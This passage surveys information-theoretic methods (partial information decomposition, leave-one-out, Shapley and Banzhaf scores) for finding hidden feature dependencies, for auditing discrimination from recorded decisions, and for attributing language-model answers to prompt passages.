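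Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues and König and colleagues both used real data on about 6,500 wines to predict quality ratings from chemical measurements. Hi-Fi, using linear regression, found synergy between density and residual sugar. Linear regression has no interaction terms, so this synergy could come only from correlation. DIP used boosted trees, which can represent interactions, but also attributed sugar's LOCO score mainly to dependence.

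The data support this explanation. Sugar is almost uncorrelated with quality (−0.03), while density has a correlation of −0.30 with quality and 0.55 with sugar. Among wines of similar density, sugar has an average correlation of 0.17 with quality. Sweeter wines tend to be denser, and denser wines tend to be lower in quality, which hides sugar's positive association with quality unless density is also known. These correlations imply that, in a linear regression, sugar alone would explain about 0.1% of the variation in quality, but adding it to density would explain about a further 2.6%.

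LOCO ranked density and sugar as the most important inputs, so it did not miss this dependency, although its scores did not show the cause. But it undervalued citric acidity, one of the best predictors on its own, because other measurements, especially volatile acidity, carry much of the same information.

For California house prices, longitude and latitude had the highest LOCO scores. DIP attributed most of these scores to synergy from interaction, since a house's location depends on both inputs. Income and proximity to the ocean were useful alone but had low LOCO scores because other inputs could replace them.

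Gains alone can't always separate interaction from correlation. König and colleagues compare two targets made from normally distributed inputs. The first is X1 + X2, with independent inputs, and the second is X1 + X2 + √6 × X1 × X2, with inputs that have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each input alone explains half of the variance and the pair explains all of it, so Hi-Fi would classify each input's contribution as purely unique. DIP shows that in the second target, an interaction that accounts for 26% of the variance cancels an equally large contribution from the dependence between the inputs.

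But DIP can miss a synergy when inputs have copies. In doubled XOR, where each XOR input appears in two fields, DIP compares one field with the other three. Those three determine the decision, so the restricted model predicts it perfectly and every term is zero. Comparing fields in pairs, as König and colleagues also did for the wine data, would reveal the interaction.

### Copies that hide a synergy

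Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, designed a method called PIDF to find synergies that copies hide. For each input, PIDF reports three quantities in information units: the standalone score, synergy and redundancy. Its synergy is the same as Hi-Fi's, the largest gain minus the standalone score. Its redundancy is the largest gain minus the leave-one-out score, so

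leave-one-out score = standalone score + synergy − redundancy

A leave-one-out score of zero can therefore hide a synergy that an equal redundancy cancels. The definitions give these values, in bits, for each input:

| Rule | Standalone | Leave-one-out | Synergy, both methods | Redundancy, Hi-Fi | Redundancy, PIDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
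| Doubled XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Hi-Fi and PIDF both detect the synergy in doubled XOR. Hi-Fi gives the same profile for XOR and doubled XOR, because it counts information as redundant only if an input can supply it alone. PIDF shows directly that the fields are replaceable, whereas an auditor using Hi-Fi would have to compare its profile with the leave-one-out score to see this.

PIDF also searches in the opposite direction from Hi-Fi. It starts with all the other inputs in the context and discards those that overlap with the input under study, checking the most closely related ones first. This lets it find the parity of three inputs, which Hi-Fi's greedy search misses. The same steps would find that parity even if every input appeared twice, a case where both leave-one-out and a scan of pairs fail.

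Synergy is harder to detect when an input has several copies. With two copies, discarding one changes nothing, because the other still replaces the input. PIDF's published algorithm discards an input when its presence makes no difference, so it discards both copies. The accompanying text, however, requires 95% certainty that an input's presence reduces the synergy before discarding it. Under that rule, both copies would stay in the context and the synergy would remain hidden, for the same reason that leave-one-out misses it.

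Westphal and colleagues tested PIDF on eight synthetic datasets, two of which combine synergy with copies. In both, the target is 0 when three random bits match and 1 otherwise. One bit alone gives no information about the target, while all three together give 0.811 bits of information. In one dataset, TERC-2, every bit has one copy, so all the standalone and leave-one-out scores are zero. In the other, TERC-1, one bit has three copies and the other two have none.

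The test was whether each method selected a smallest set of inputs that keeps all the information:

| Dataset | Inputs needed | PIDF | Forward selection | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain XOR | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| TERC-1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| TERC-2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3, plus 3 copies |

PIDF selected the correct inputs on all eight datasets. The forward method, by Wollstadt and colleagues, adds one input at a time, so it selects nothing when no input is informative on its own. Permutation importance, computed on a random forest, found both inputs of plain XOR, as the theory predicts for a form of leave-one-out. On TERC-1 it selected two inputs and missed a third, as expected if the copies hid the importance of the bit they duplicated. On TERC-2 it kept all six inputs, probably because the forest relied partly on each copy, so shuffling either one made the predictions somewhat worse.

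These results are good evidence that a search over contexts can find what leave-one-out misses, at least with six inputs and clean binary data. However, estimating the information with neural networks took 45 minutes on a GPU cluster for the TERC datasets, which had only 1,000 records each. Westphal and colleagues offer an estimator that is about ten times faster, but its values show only relative importance.

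PIDF also assumes that inputs can't reveal more about another input together than they do separately. One of its own test datasets breaks this assumption, because its input F0 is the sum of two coins that each give 0.5 bits about F0 but together give 1.5. PIDF still made the right selection there. Its steps also work on Rauh's three secret shares, which break the assumption completely, so PIDF can work even when the assumption fails.

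Westphal and colleagues added a copy of one input to each of three real datasets, copying longitude in the California housing data. PIDF gave the copied input about the same standalone score and synergy as before, but now labelled its information redundant. In the original housing data, PIDF found synergy between longitude and latitude, in agreement with DIP.

### Profiles compared with PID

Neither PIDF nor Hi-Fi is a PID in the strict sense, despite PIDF's name. PID atoms add up to the total information, but these methods give each input its own profile, and the profiles overlap. In XOR, each of the two inputs gets 1 bit of synergy even though the decision contains only 1 bit. In doubled XOR, the four inputs get 1 bit each.

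With only two inputs, Hi-Fi in bits satisfies the three PID equations, but redundancy and synergy can't both be nonzero. Each input's only possible contexts are the other input and nothing, so its two gains are the leave-one-out score and the standalone score. Redundancy is zero if the leave-one-out score is larger, and synergy is zero if the standalone score is larger. For the AND rule, Hi-Fi gives no redundancy and 0.189 bits of synergy, the lowest synergy the equations allow.

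Hi-Fi can therefore never detect both redundancy and synergy when there are only two inputs. Griffith and Koch's system of shared letters and XORed digits has 1 bit of each under their measure, but Hi-Fi gives zero for both and classifies the two inputs' contributions as purely unique. Williams and Beer introduced PID to avoid this cancellation. With three or more inputs, Hi-Fi can detect both, because the smallest and largest gains may come from different contexts.

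Lazic and colleagues present the lack of atoms as an advantage because their method doesn't need a disputed definition of redundancy. That is reasonable, and the largest gain means the same thing under any definition. But the names of the parts can still mislead readers. Lazic and colleagues found that redundancy dominated in breast cancer gene data, and noted that PIDF had found less redundancy and synergy in a similar analysis. The two methods define redundancy differently, so the amounts are not directly comparable.

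Hi-Fi and PIDF compute all their quantities by comparing groups of inputs with and without one member, so their success on hidden synergies is evidence for testing inputs in groups, and only indirectly for PID.

### Masking a fixed model

Hi-Fi retrains a model for every context, so it describes what a new model could learn. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, adapted it to a model already in use. Their method, Stochastic Hi-Fi, keeps the inputs in a set C, replaces the others with values Z from a background distribution, and averages the loss:

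L(C) = average over Z of loss(f(inputs in C, Z for the rest), y)

The gain from input i is L(C) − L(C and i), and U, R and S follow from the smallest, standalone and largest gains as before. For a pair of inputs i and j, the method measures how much the presence of j changes the gain from i:

Δ(C) = gain(i | C and j) − gain(i | C)

The pair's synergy is the largest positive value of Δ in any context, and its redundancy is the absolute value of the most negative Δ. The method stores each input set's loss in a table because many comparisons use the same loss. When there are too many contexts to test, it samples them at random. Sampling can miss the contexts with the smallest and largest gains, and so overestimate the unique parts and underestimate the largest gain.

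Aghilar and colleagues prove a theorem about the parity of three inputs, or three-way XOR. They assume a perfect model, squared loss and a background of fair coin flips. If any of the three inputs is missing, the model's output is right half the time, so the expected loss is 1/2. If all three are present, the loss is 0. Adding an input therefore reduces the loss only when both others are present, and then by 1/2. Each input's profile is U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2.

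The theorem compares this profile with interaction scores for pairs of inputs. Some of these, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, give every pair a score of zero, because two inputs have no effect without the third. The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's effect with and without the third input. The effect is 1/2 or −1/2 with it and 0 without it, so the average is 1/4 or −1/4. The pair scores therefore show either no interaction or what looks like a weak interaction between two inputs.

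The theorem is a fair criticism of pair scores but not of leave-one-out. With all three inputs present the loss is 0, and masking any one of them raises it to 1/2. Each active input therefore has a leave-one-out score of 1/2, equal to its synergy in Stochastic Hi-Fi, and an irrelevant fourth input scores zero. An interaction index that scores triples would also detect the effect. Aghilar and colleagues correctly object that one number per group still does not separate unique, redundant and synergistic parts, but their objection is about describing a dependency rather than detecting it.

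They also trained small neural networks on three-way XOR and report that Stochastic Hi-Fi recovers up to 411 times as much signal as pair scores. This ratio is the combined size of the method's unique, synergistic and redundant values divided by the size of the pair score. Where the correct pair score is zero, the ratio mostly reflects how close to zero the trained network's pair score is, and it would be infinite for a perfect model.

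For the Shapley interaction index, the theorem implies a ratio of 2 (1/2 divided by 1/4), but the reported ratio is 411. Aghilar and colleagues do not explain the difference, though positive and negative scores may have cancelled when they averaged over cases. The ratio does not mean that the method found 411 times as many dependencies, and it does not compare the method with leave-one-out.

Stochastic Hi-Fi should have an advantage over leave-one-out where inputs can replace one another. In the form with three copies of each XOR input, for example, the model takes a majority vote, so masking one field never changes its decision. If we keep all three copies of the second input but only one of the first, and fill the two gaps with values from another applicant, those two values always match each other. They therefore outvote the real one, and the model is wrong half the time. Restoring one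 missing copy corrects the vote and lowers the loss from 1/2 to 0. The largest gain for that copy is therefore 1/2, although its leave-one-out score is zero.

The closest published test is on a synthetic dataset called Synth3. It has eight inputs: a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, one unique input and a synergistic group of three. The redundant inputs are separate from the synergistic ones, so the test does not include copies that hide a synergy. Aghilar and colleagues trained networks with five random seeds and correlated the method's values with the known roles:

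| Quantity | Average correlation with the known roles |
|---|---|
| Unique part of each input | 0.978 |
| Synergy of each pair | 0.912 |
| Synergy of each input | 0.846 |
| Redundancy of each pair | 0.261 |
| Redundancy of each input | 0.185 |

The method recovered unique information and synergy well but redundancy poorly. The correlation for each input's redundancy also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.464. One possible reason is that the known roles are defined by the data, while masking measures how the network uses its inputs. When two inputs are interchangeable, one trained network may rely on both and another on only one. If so, some of the low correlation reflects real differences between networks, but the test can't separate these from errors in the method.

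The results also depended on the choice of background. When Aghilar and colleagues replaced a background of fair coins with one drawn from the data, redundancy changed by a median of 9.8% and synergy by a median of 5.4% across their tabular tests. They advise auditors to try several plausible backgrounds and report how much the results change. They also applied the method to chest X-rays and to internal parts of a language model, where nobody knows the true dependencies.

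## Discrimination audits that use recorded decisions

Masking requires a model that the auditor can rerun, but discrimination auditors often have only records of past decisions. According to *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), an outside agency that audits a bank may see only the model's loan predictions, because privacy rules often stop the bank from sharing its data. Auditors also can't rerun decisions that people helped make. For example, if an admissions committee weighs a model's score against its own impression of each applicant, two applicants with identical forms can get different answers.

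An auditor who has the forms, the decisions and a protected attribute such as race or gender can measure how much information the decisions carry about that attribute, and can identify which fields could have supplied it. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) uses PID for the second task.

### Dividing a disparity among features

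Let Z be the protected attribute and Ŷ the decision. The disparity is I(Z;Ŷ), in bits. It is zero when both groups receive each decision at the same rate, and 1 bit when the groups are equal in size and always get opposite decisions.

For auditors who do have the model, Dutta and colleagues define an interventional contribution. With two features, the contribution of X1 is

½ [D(X1,X2) − D(X2)] + ½ [D(X1) − D(none)]

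where D(S) is the disparity in the model's output when the auditor supplies only the features in S and fixes the others at constants. The first bracket is the leave-one-out score of X1 and the second is its standalone score. With more features, the average runs over every order in which the auditor could add them. This is a Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's reward among its members.

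Auditors who have only records can use the potential contribution, which replaces D(S) with R(S), the redundant information about Z that the decision and the features in S both provide. The target of this PID is the protected attribute Z, and the two sources are the decision and the features in S taken together. Because there are only two sources, Bertschinger and colleagues' definition applies.

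### Duplicates, amplification and masking

Dutta and colleagues compare the two measures on three invented admissions rules. In each, Z and U are independent fair bits, and U represents ability. The leave-one-out scores below follow from the definition of D. Each pair of numbers is in bits and lists the value for X1 first.

| Example | Features | Decision | Disparity | Leave-one-out | Interventional | Potential |
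|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | X1 = X2 = Z + U | X1 | 1/2 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Amplification | X1 = Z + U, X2 = U | X1 − X2 = Z | 1 | 1, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| Masking | X1 = Z, X2 = U | Z XOR U | 0 | 0, −1 | 1/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

None of these values depends on the disputed definition of redundancy, because the PID equations determine R(S) in every case if no atom is negative.

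In the duplicates example, the two features, X1 and X2, are scores in two courses. A score of 0 or 2 identifies the applicant's group, while a score of 1 provides no information about it. Half the applicants score 1, so the disparity is 1/2 bit. The model uses only X1, yet half the potential contribution is assigned to X2. Dutta and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the whole disparity would return if the admissions committee dropped X1 and retrained the model on X2. Dutta and Hamman (2023), in *A Review of Partial Information Decomposition in Algorithmic Fairness and Explainability*, note that neither interventional contributions nor SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, accounts for such substitutes. The even split is a useful warning about retraining, but it is wrong as a description of the current model, which doesn't use X2.

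The potential contribution can also find dependencies that leave-one-out misses. Suppose the form contains two copies of Z XOR U and two copies of U, and the decision equals Z. This is doubled XOR with the protected attribute as the secret, so every leave-one-out and standalone score computed from the records is zero. Each field still has a potential contribution of 1/4 bit, because in some orders it completes a pair that reveals Z. As with Hi-Fi and PIDF, the method finds the dependency mainly because it tests fields in groups. Since the decision equals Z, R(S) equals I(Z;S), and a Shapley average of ordinary mutual information would give the same result. The four equal scores also don't show which fields combine to reveal Z.

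In the amplification example, X2 is independent of the protected attribute Z but allows the model to recover Z from X1. Real data can disclose group membership in a similar way. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, where a combination of pages can reveal gender even if no single page does. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes earlier work as looking for proxies by measuring each feature's correlation or mutual information with Z. An auditor who used this approach would not flag X2. Leave-one-out gives both features positive scores, because fixing X2 at a constant halves the disparity and fixing X1 removes it. The model only subtracts one feature from the other, so the synergy comes from correlated features rather than from an interaction, a distinction that DIP draws.

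Dutta and colleagues also simulated 10,000 admissions in which a test score mixed gender with ability and reference letters reflected ability alone. A manual evaluation added random noise to the final score. The letters were independent of gender, but they received a potential contribution because the letters and test score together shared more information about gender with the decision than the test score alone did.

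The masking rule admits high scorers from one group and low scorers from the other. The disparity is zero because the groups have equal admission rates, even though the decision for every applicant depends on the protected attribute. Potential contributions can't be negative and can't add up to more than the disparity, so they are all zero whenever the disparity is zero.

Leave-one-out also gives Z a score of zero here. With Z fixed, the decision depends only on U, so the disparity is still zero. With U fixed, the decision completely determines Z and the disparity rises to 1 bit, which gives U a score of −1. An auditor who relied on these scores might conclude that Z is harmless and that U makes the process fairer. Z's standalone score is 1 bit, so adding features one at a time detects Z's effect, which leave-one-out misses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*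 proves a related result for Shapley attributions of individual outputs. A model's output can be independent of a protected attribute when its attributions are not, and vice versa.

### Choosing the target

The records in the masking example contain the dependence, and an auditor can find it by making the decision the target and Z and U the sources. This is the plain XOR rule again, so I(Ŷ;Z,U) is 1 bit, all of it synergy, and the leave-one-out score of Z is also 1 bit. Removing Z therefore gives it the lowest importance if the auditor tracks the disparity and the highest if the auditor tracks the decision.

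An auditor can use Z as the target to learn which features could disclose group membership, or use the decision as the target to learn which features predict the decision, whether or not they are related to Z. A large atom for the decision is therefore not evidence of discrimination by itself. In the duplicates example, the two course scores share 1.5 bits of redundant information about the decision but only 0.5 bits about Z.

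The choice of atom also matters. If Z stays the target and the sources are Ŷ and U, the PID again contains 1 bit of synergy. Potential contributions exclude this bit because they use only redundancy.

An auditor who finds the synergy still has to know what U represents. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, point out that if U is a coin toss, the masking rule gives every applicant the same chance and could count as protection against discrimination. But the same formula is unfair if U indicates whether an applicant's income is above a threshold.

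### Features exempted by business necessity

US employment law lets an employer defend a disparity that comes from a genuine job requirement. A coding test for software engineers might qualify. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court ruled against the employer after finding that certain aptitude tests did not qualify. An auditor may therefore want to know how much of a disparity the required features, Xc, can explain.

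*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* splits the disparity into two atoms:

I(Z;Ŷ) = unique information in Ŷ + redundancy between Ŷ and Xc

Redundancy is the exempt part, since the required features supply the same information about Z. The unique information is the part they can't explain.

An older approach measures I(Z;Ŷ|Xc), the disparity among people with equal scores on the required features. PID shows why this can raise a false alarm. Suppose the coding test score is Z + U, where U is true ability, so the test favours one group. The employer also learns U from candidates' code samples and hires on U alone. Among candidates with a test score of 1, everyone hired is from the disadvantaged group and everyone rejected is from the favoured group, because a disadvantaged candidate needs more ability to reach the same score. I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) is therefore 1/2 bit, all of it synergy. The unique information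 is zero, correctly, since the employer ignores Z.

As with synergy, auditors can give a range for the unique information without choosing a definition. If no atom is negative, the unique information is at most the smaller of I(Z;Ŷ) and I(Z;Ŷ|Xc), and at least the larger of zero and I(Z;Ŷ) − I(Z;Xc). In the code-sample example, the upper limit is zero.

Unique information can miss discrimination that is masked. If an employer shows a job advertisement to men with high test scores and women with low ones, the disparity is zero, so its unique part is zero too. The conditional mutual information I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) is 1 bit, so it detects the problem. Partial masking can also hide much of a disparity. Suppose hiring depends on the total Z + U1 + U2, where U1 is a fair coding test and Z + U2 is a biased aptitude test that the job does not require. The total gives only 0.311 bits of information about Z.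 Someone who also knew U1 and U2 could work out Z exactly, so the full influence of Z is 1 bit. The paper proposes a measure that detects this full bit, but computing it requires a causal model of how the features arise, including the unobserved abilities.

Experiments on simulated advertising data confirmed both kinds of error. The researchers trained neural networks with a penalty on one measure of disparity at a time. When a required feature masked the network's dependence on political views, penalising unique information had almost no effect, while penalising I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) reduced the hidden disparity. When a different feature masked the dependence, only a penalty that also conditioned on that feature worked, so the researchers had to suspect the feature in advance. When the required feature could explain almost all of any disparity, penalising I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) made the network much less accurate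 and slightly increased the actual disparity.

The paper also audited networks trained on two public datasets. On Adult, a set of US census records, the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The protected attribute was gender and the required feature was weekly working hours. An ordinary network had both unique information and synergy. A network trained to equalise predictions between men and women had a lower I(Z;Ŷ), but its I(Z;Ŷ|Xc) now exceeded its I(Z;Ŷ). The excess could be masked discrimination or a false alarm like the one in the code-sample example, and the records aren't enough to tell which.

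### Trade-offs between measures of group fairness

Auditors disagree about which disparity to measure in the first place. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, compare three common standards. Let Y be the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays:

- Statistical parity requires equal decision rates in both groups. Its gap is I(Z;Ŷ).
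- Equalized odds requires equal decision rates among people with the same outcome. Its gap is I(Z;Ŷ|Y).
- Predictive parity requires equal outcome rates among people who received the same decision. Its gap is I(Z;Y|Ŷ).

With Z as the target and the decision and outcome as sources, each gap is the sum of two atoms. The statistical parity gap is redundancy plus the unique information in the decision. The equalized odds gap is that same unique information plus synergy. The predictive parity gap is synergy plus the unique information in the outcome. If a lender approves members of one group who will repay and members of the other who will default, all the information about Z is synergy. The statistical parity gap is then zero, and the other two gaps are 1 bit each.

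Hamman and Dutta trained networks on Adult with penalties for different gaps and measured the atoms, in bits:

| Penalty | Redundancy | Unique to decision | Synergy | Unique to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| Predictive parity | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Equalized odds | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| All three | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.037 |

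Redundancy and the information unique to the outcome always add up to I(Z;Y), which is about 0.037 bits and depends on the data, not the model. Training can only move this information between the statistical parity gap and the predictive parity gap. With all three penalties, the full amount ends up in the predictive parity gap. A model that made the same prediction for everyone would have the same four atoms, so the zeros in the last row don't show that the model is useful.

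The trade-offs themselves don't require PID. They follow from the chain rule of mutual information:

I(Z;Y) + I(Z;Ŷ|Y) = I(Z;Ŷ) + I(Z;Y|Ŷ)

For example, if equalized odds holds, the other two gaps must add up to I(Z;Y). PID also measures the overlaps between gaps, which show how much reducing one gap could reduce another.

Dutta and Hamman's review describes a similar split when several banks train a shared model. If the model favours men at one bank and women at another, each bank discriminates, but the combined approval rates for men and women can be equal. The hidden disparity is synergistic information about gender, available only from the decision and the bank's identity together. Comparing men's and women's approval rates within each bank would also reveal it.

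### Recent audits

No audit that uses PID to look for discrimination in real decisions appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Among recent PID audits, *Auditing Algorithmic Bias in Transformer-Based Trading* (2025) examines financial trading models, and *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) examines attempts to make language models forget information. The fairness studies on the public datasets Adult and German Credit used real people's records, but the decisions came from networks that the researchers had trained.

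Recent fairness audits use other methods. *FairLint-DL* (2026) changes protected attributes and reruns the model. On 500 people from the Adult dataset, the prediction changed for 96%, and the average score for individual discrimination was 0.619 bits out of a possible 1. This is direct evidence about the model, but the score covers age, race, sex and native country together, so it doesn't show which of them matters. For auditors who can't rerun the model, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) combines records with causal assumptions. It applies this to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

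### What records can establish about the model

An auditor can establish a disparity from records, subject to estimation errors that grow with the number of fields. If a decision depends only on the form and random noise, I(Z;Ŷ|form) is zero, so a value clearly above zero means that something outside the form also played a part, such as a reviewer's impression of the applicant. This factor need not be the protected attribute. The employer who hired on code samples would also produce a positive value if the form listed only the test score.

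Dutta and colleagues instead use the part of the disparity that remains after potential contributions are removed. This remainder is the unique information about Z in the decision, relative to the whole form. This test is more cautious but misses more. If the form records only U and a reviewer applies the masking rule, the remainder is zero, while I(Z;Ŷ|form) is 1 bit. Both tests fail if the form contains a field that determines Z, because a reviewer could ignore the form and decide on race alone, and both tests would attribute the disparity to that field.

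Knowing a model's rule doesn't always settle whether the model discriminates. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* proves this with two cases in which a model receives a test score and the protected attribute Z, and outputs their XOR. In one case, the test measures ability correctly for one group and gives reversed results for the other. The XOR undoes the reversal, so the decision reflects ability alone. In the other case, the test is correct for everyone, and the same XOR selects able people from one group and less able people from the other. The four combinations of score and group are equally common in both cases and lead to the same decisions, so no calculation on these records, including PID and leave-one-out, can tell the cases apart. Rerunning the model wouldn't help, because the cases differ only in how the test scores arise.

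Rerunning the model does help when the auditor is unsure which rule the model uses, as with COPY. In the duplicates example, one test on an applicant with X1 = 2 and X2 = 0 would show whether the model uses X1, X2 or their average, because the output would be 2, 0 or 1 respectively. An auditor who can run only a few tests should therefore use them on combinations that are missing from the records.

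## Removing inputs from language and vision models

An auditor who can rerun a model can remove inputs and doesn't have to rely on recorded decisions. For a language model, these inputs are usually sentences or passages in the prompt. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant which country a film's director was born in, and a search tool adds four passages to the prompt. Passages 1 and 2 each name the director, and passages 3 and 4 each give the director's birthplace. The assistant answers correctly, and the auditor wants to know which passages it relied on.

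Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a passage s as

log p(answer | question, all passages) − log p(answer | question, all passages except s)

The auditor deletes the passage, keeps the original answer fixed, and measures how much less likely the model is to produce that answer. If the probability falls from 80% to 10%, the score is log2(8) = 3 bits. Language models accept prompts of different lengths, so this requires no retraining or replacement values.

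For simplicity, suppose the model answers correctly exactly when the prompt contains both facts, and that a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. This gives the same pattern as doubled XOR. All four leave-one-out scores and all four standalone scores are zero, and the smallest sufficient groups are {13}, {14}, {23} and {24}.

### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

With n passages, leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs of the model, each on almost the whole prompt. Liu and colleagues use several shortcuts. They store intermediate results, since a language model processes text from left to right and deleting passage 7 doesn't change its calculations for passages 1 to 6. This halves the work in theory and made scoring about 1.6 times as fast in practice. They also delete whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. Finally, they run the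 deletions on a smaller model from the same family. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one. Combined, the shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times faster, so that explaining an answer takes less time than generating it.

These shortcuts approximate the leave-one-out score, so they can miss the same dependencies. If the four film passages are separate paragraphs, each scores zero, which gives the search no basis for keeping any of them. The search could still find the dependency if it selected passages 1 and 3 by chance. The method scores sentences in a shortened prompt that contains only the selected paragraphs, so deleting either passage would then remove a fact, and both would get high scores.

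Liu and colleagues also provide some evidence on how often joint effects occur. They compared the effect of deleting a whole HotpotQA paragraph with the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences one at a time, and found a correlation of 0.97. If paragraphs often contained two sentences that could replace each other, deleting the paragraph would often have a large effect while the sum stayed near zero. Such cases therefore seem uncommon within Wikipedia paragraphs, which rarely repeat information. But the comparison can't detect copies in different paragraphs, and a few high-scoring paragraphs could account for much of the correlation.

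In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) present a more recent method, in which the number of model calls doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. They give each passage a weight w between 0 (fully present) and 1 (fully removed), and approximate the output near the full prompt by a polynomial in these weights. Each call measures how the output changes when all the weights move at once in a random direction, and averaging over many directions recovers the effect of each passage. For an error of about ε, the method needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε calls, and they prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better. Each call takes more compute than an ordinary run, and the guarantee assumes that the higher-order terms of the polynomial shrink quickly.

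Their experiment was small, using one prompt with 12 passages and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The higher-order terms did shrink, and the estimates varied less than those from an older sketching method. They acknowledge that testing each passage directly may be faster when there are only 12.

This method also targets the leave-one-out score, but its by-products might reveal some hidden dependencies. Suppose two passages are copies and the output is 1 − w1w2, which falls to 0 only when both are gone. The leave-one-out scores depend on terms that contain a single weight, and this output has none. The random directions pick up the product w1w2, but the algorithm averages it away as noise. The algorithm also estimates how noisy each passage's score is. A passage with a noisy score near zero probably interacts with another passage, so an auditor could use the noise estimate as a warning.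 Liaw and colleagues don't test this use.

### Repeated passages and things the model already knows

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied repeated context directly in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*. To compute their score, RISE, they take the conditional mutual information between one part of the prompt and the output, given all the other parts, and divide it by the total for all parts. The conditional mutual information is the leave-one-out score in bits.

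They want to stop repetition from inflating a passage's importance, so they count it as a success when a copy gets no credit. They give the example of a traveller who gets the same directions from two people, and argue that the first person should get most of the credit. The formula can't do this because, as they prove, it treats copies alike and gives both zero. They also state that adding a redundant passage leaves the other scores unchanged, but when the new passage copies an informative one, the informative passage's score drops to zero. In the film example, every score and the total are zero, which makes the division meaningless. They advise reporting when the total is close to zero, and that report would be an auditor's only sign of the hidden dependency.

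The experiments duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of prompts for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and compared explanations only where the output stayed the same. One measure was how far each method spread credit across copies, with lower values counted as better. On 20 examples, attention weights (the model's internal weighting of its input) scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and a deletion method 0.73. A separate breakdown gives RISE a score of 0.07 under duplication, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

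On 30 prompts with overlapping passages, attention scored 0.84, while RISE and plain leave-one-out both scored 0.014. RISE and leave-one-out also had identical results, down to the standard deviation, in a test of whether their top-ranked parts mattered more than their bottom-ranked ones. The theory predicts this for two versions of the same score. The low score of 0.014 is good if the goal is to avoid crediting repetition, but bad for an auditor looking for joint dependencies, because overlapping passages may get little credit no matter how much the model needs one of them. The study doesn't report what happens when all the overlapping passages are removed together.

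Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, did test groups of passages. They gave language models cybersecurity questions with six relevant passages each and measured how much of the accuracy gained from the passages remained after removing some of them. With Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, they used AttriBoT to rank the passages:

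| Passages kept | Share of the accuracy gain that remained |
|---|---|
| Top passage only | 56% |
| The other five | 93% |
| Top three | 78% |
| The other three | 76% |

Either half of the passages alone produced about three quarters of the gain. An auditor who deleted only the top passage would see a loss of 7% and could easily conclude that the model hardly used it. The passages overlap partly because all six were chosen for their relevance to the same question. But search tools choose passages in a similar way, so real prompts may contain more passages that can replace one another than the Wikipedia paragraphs suggest.

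A passage can also duplicate something the model learned in training. Trinh and colleagues trained the models further on documents that supplied half of the passages, then scored the passages again. The new rankings had an agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56 with the old ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores tended to fall for the methods that use the answer's probability, including AttriBoT. Using the scores to infer whether a model already knew a passage's content was about as accurate as guessing.

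Deleting passages together doesn't solve this problem. If the assistant already knows where the director was born, deleting passages 3 and 4 changes nothing. This result correctly describes the effect of the prompt, but the answer can still depend on the fact. PID wouldn't help either, because the assistant's stored knowledge doesn't vary between prompts and so can't act as a source.

### Interaction scores

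The main alternative to PID for finding joint dependencies is to score the interactions between inputs. For inputs i and j and a set C of other inputs that are present, the interaction is

f(C, i and j) − f(C and i) − f(C and j) + f(C)

The interaction is positive when the two inputs have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when their effects overlap. In the film example, with only passage 3 in the background, passages 1 and 2 have an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either one completes the answer. With nothing in the background, passages 1 and 3 have an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because the model needs both.

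Since the result depends on the background, an interaction index averages over backgrounds. The Banzhaf index weights every background equally, and the Shapley interaction index weights them by size. Both extend scores for single inputs. A passage's Banzhaf value is the average effect of adding it to every combination of the others. Passage 1 has an effect only when passage 2 is absent and at least one of passages 3 and 4 is present, which happens in 3/8 of combinations. The scores for the film example are:

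| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each passage | 0 |
| Standalone, each passage | 0 |
| Shapley value, each passage | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf value, each passage | 3/8 |
| Banzhaf interaction, a passage and its copy | −3/4 |
| Banzhaf interaction, each pair that gives the answer | 1/4 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values show that all four passages matter, which leave-one-out misses. The pair scores also show which passages can replace each other and which work together.

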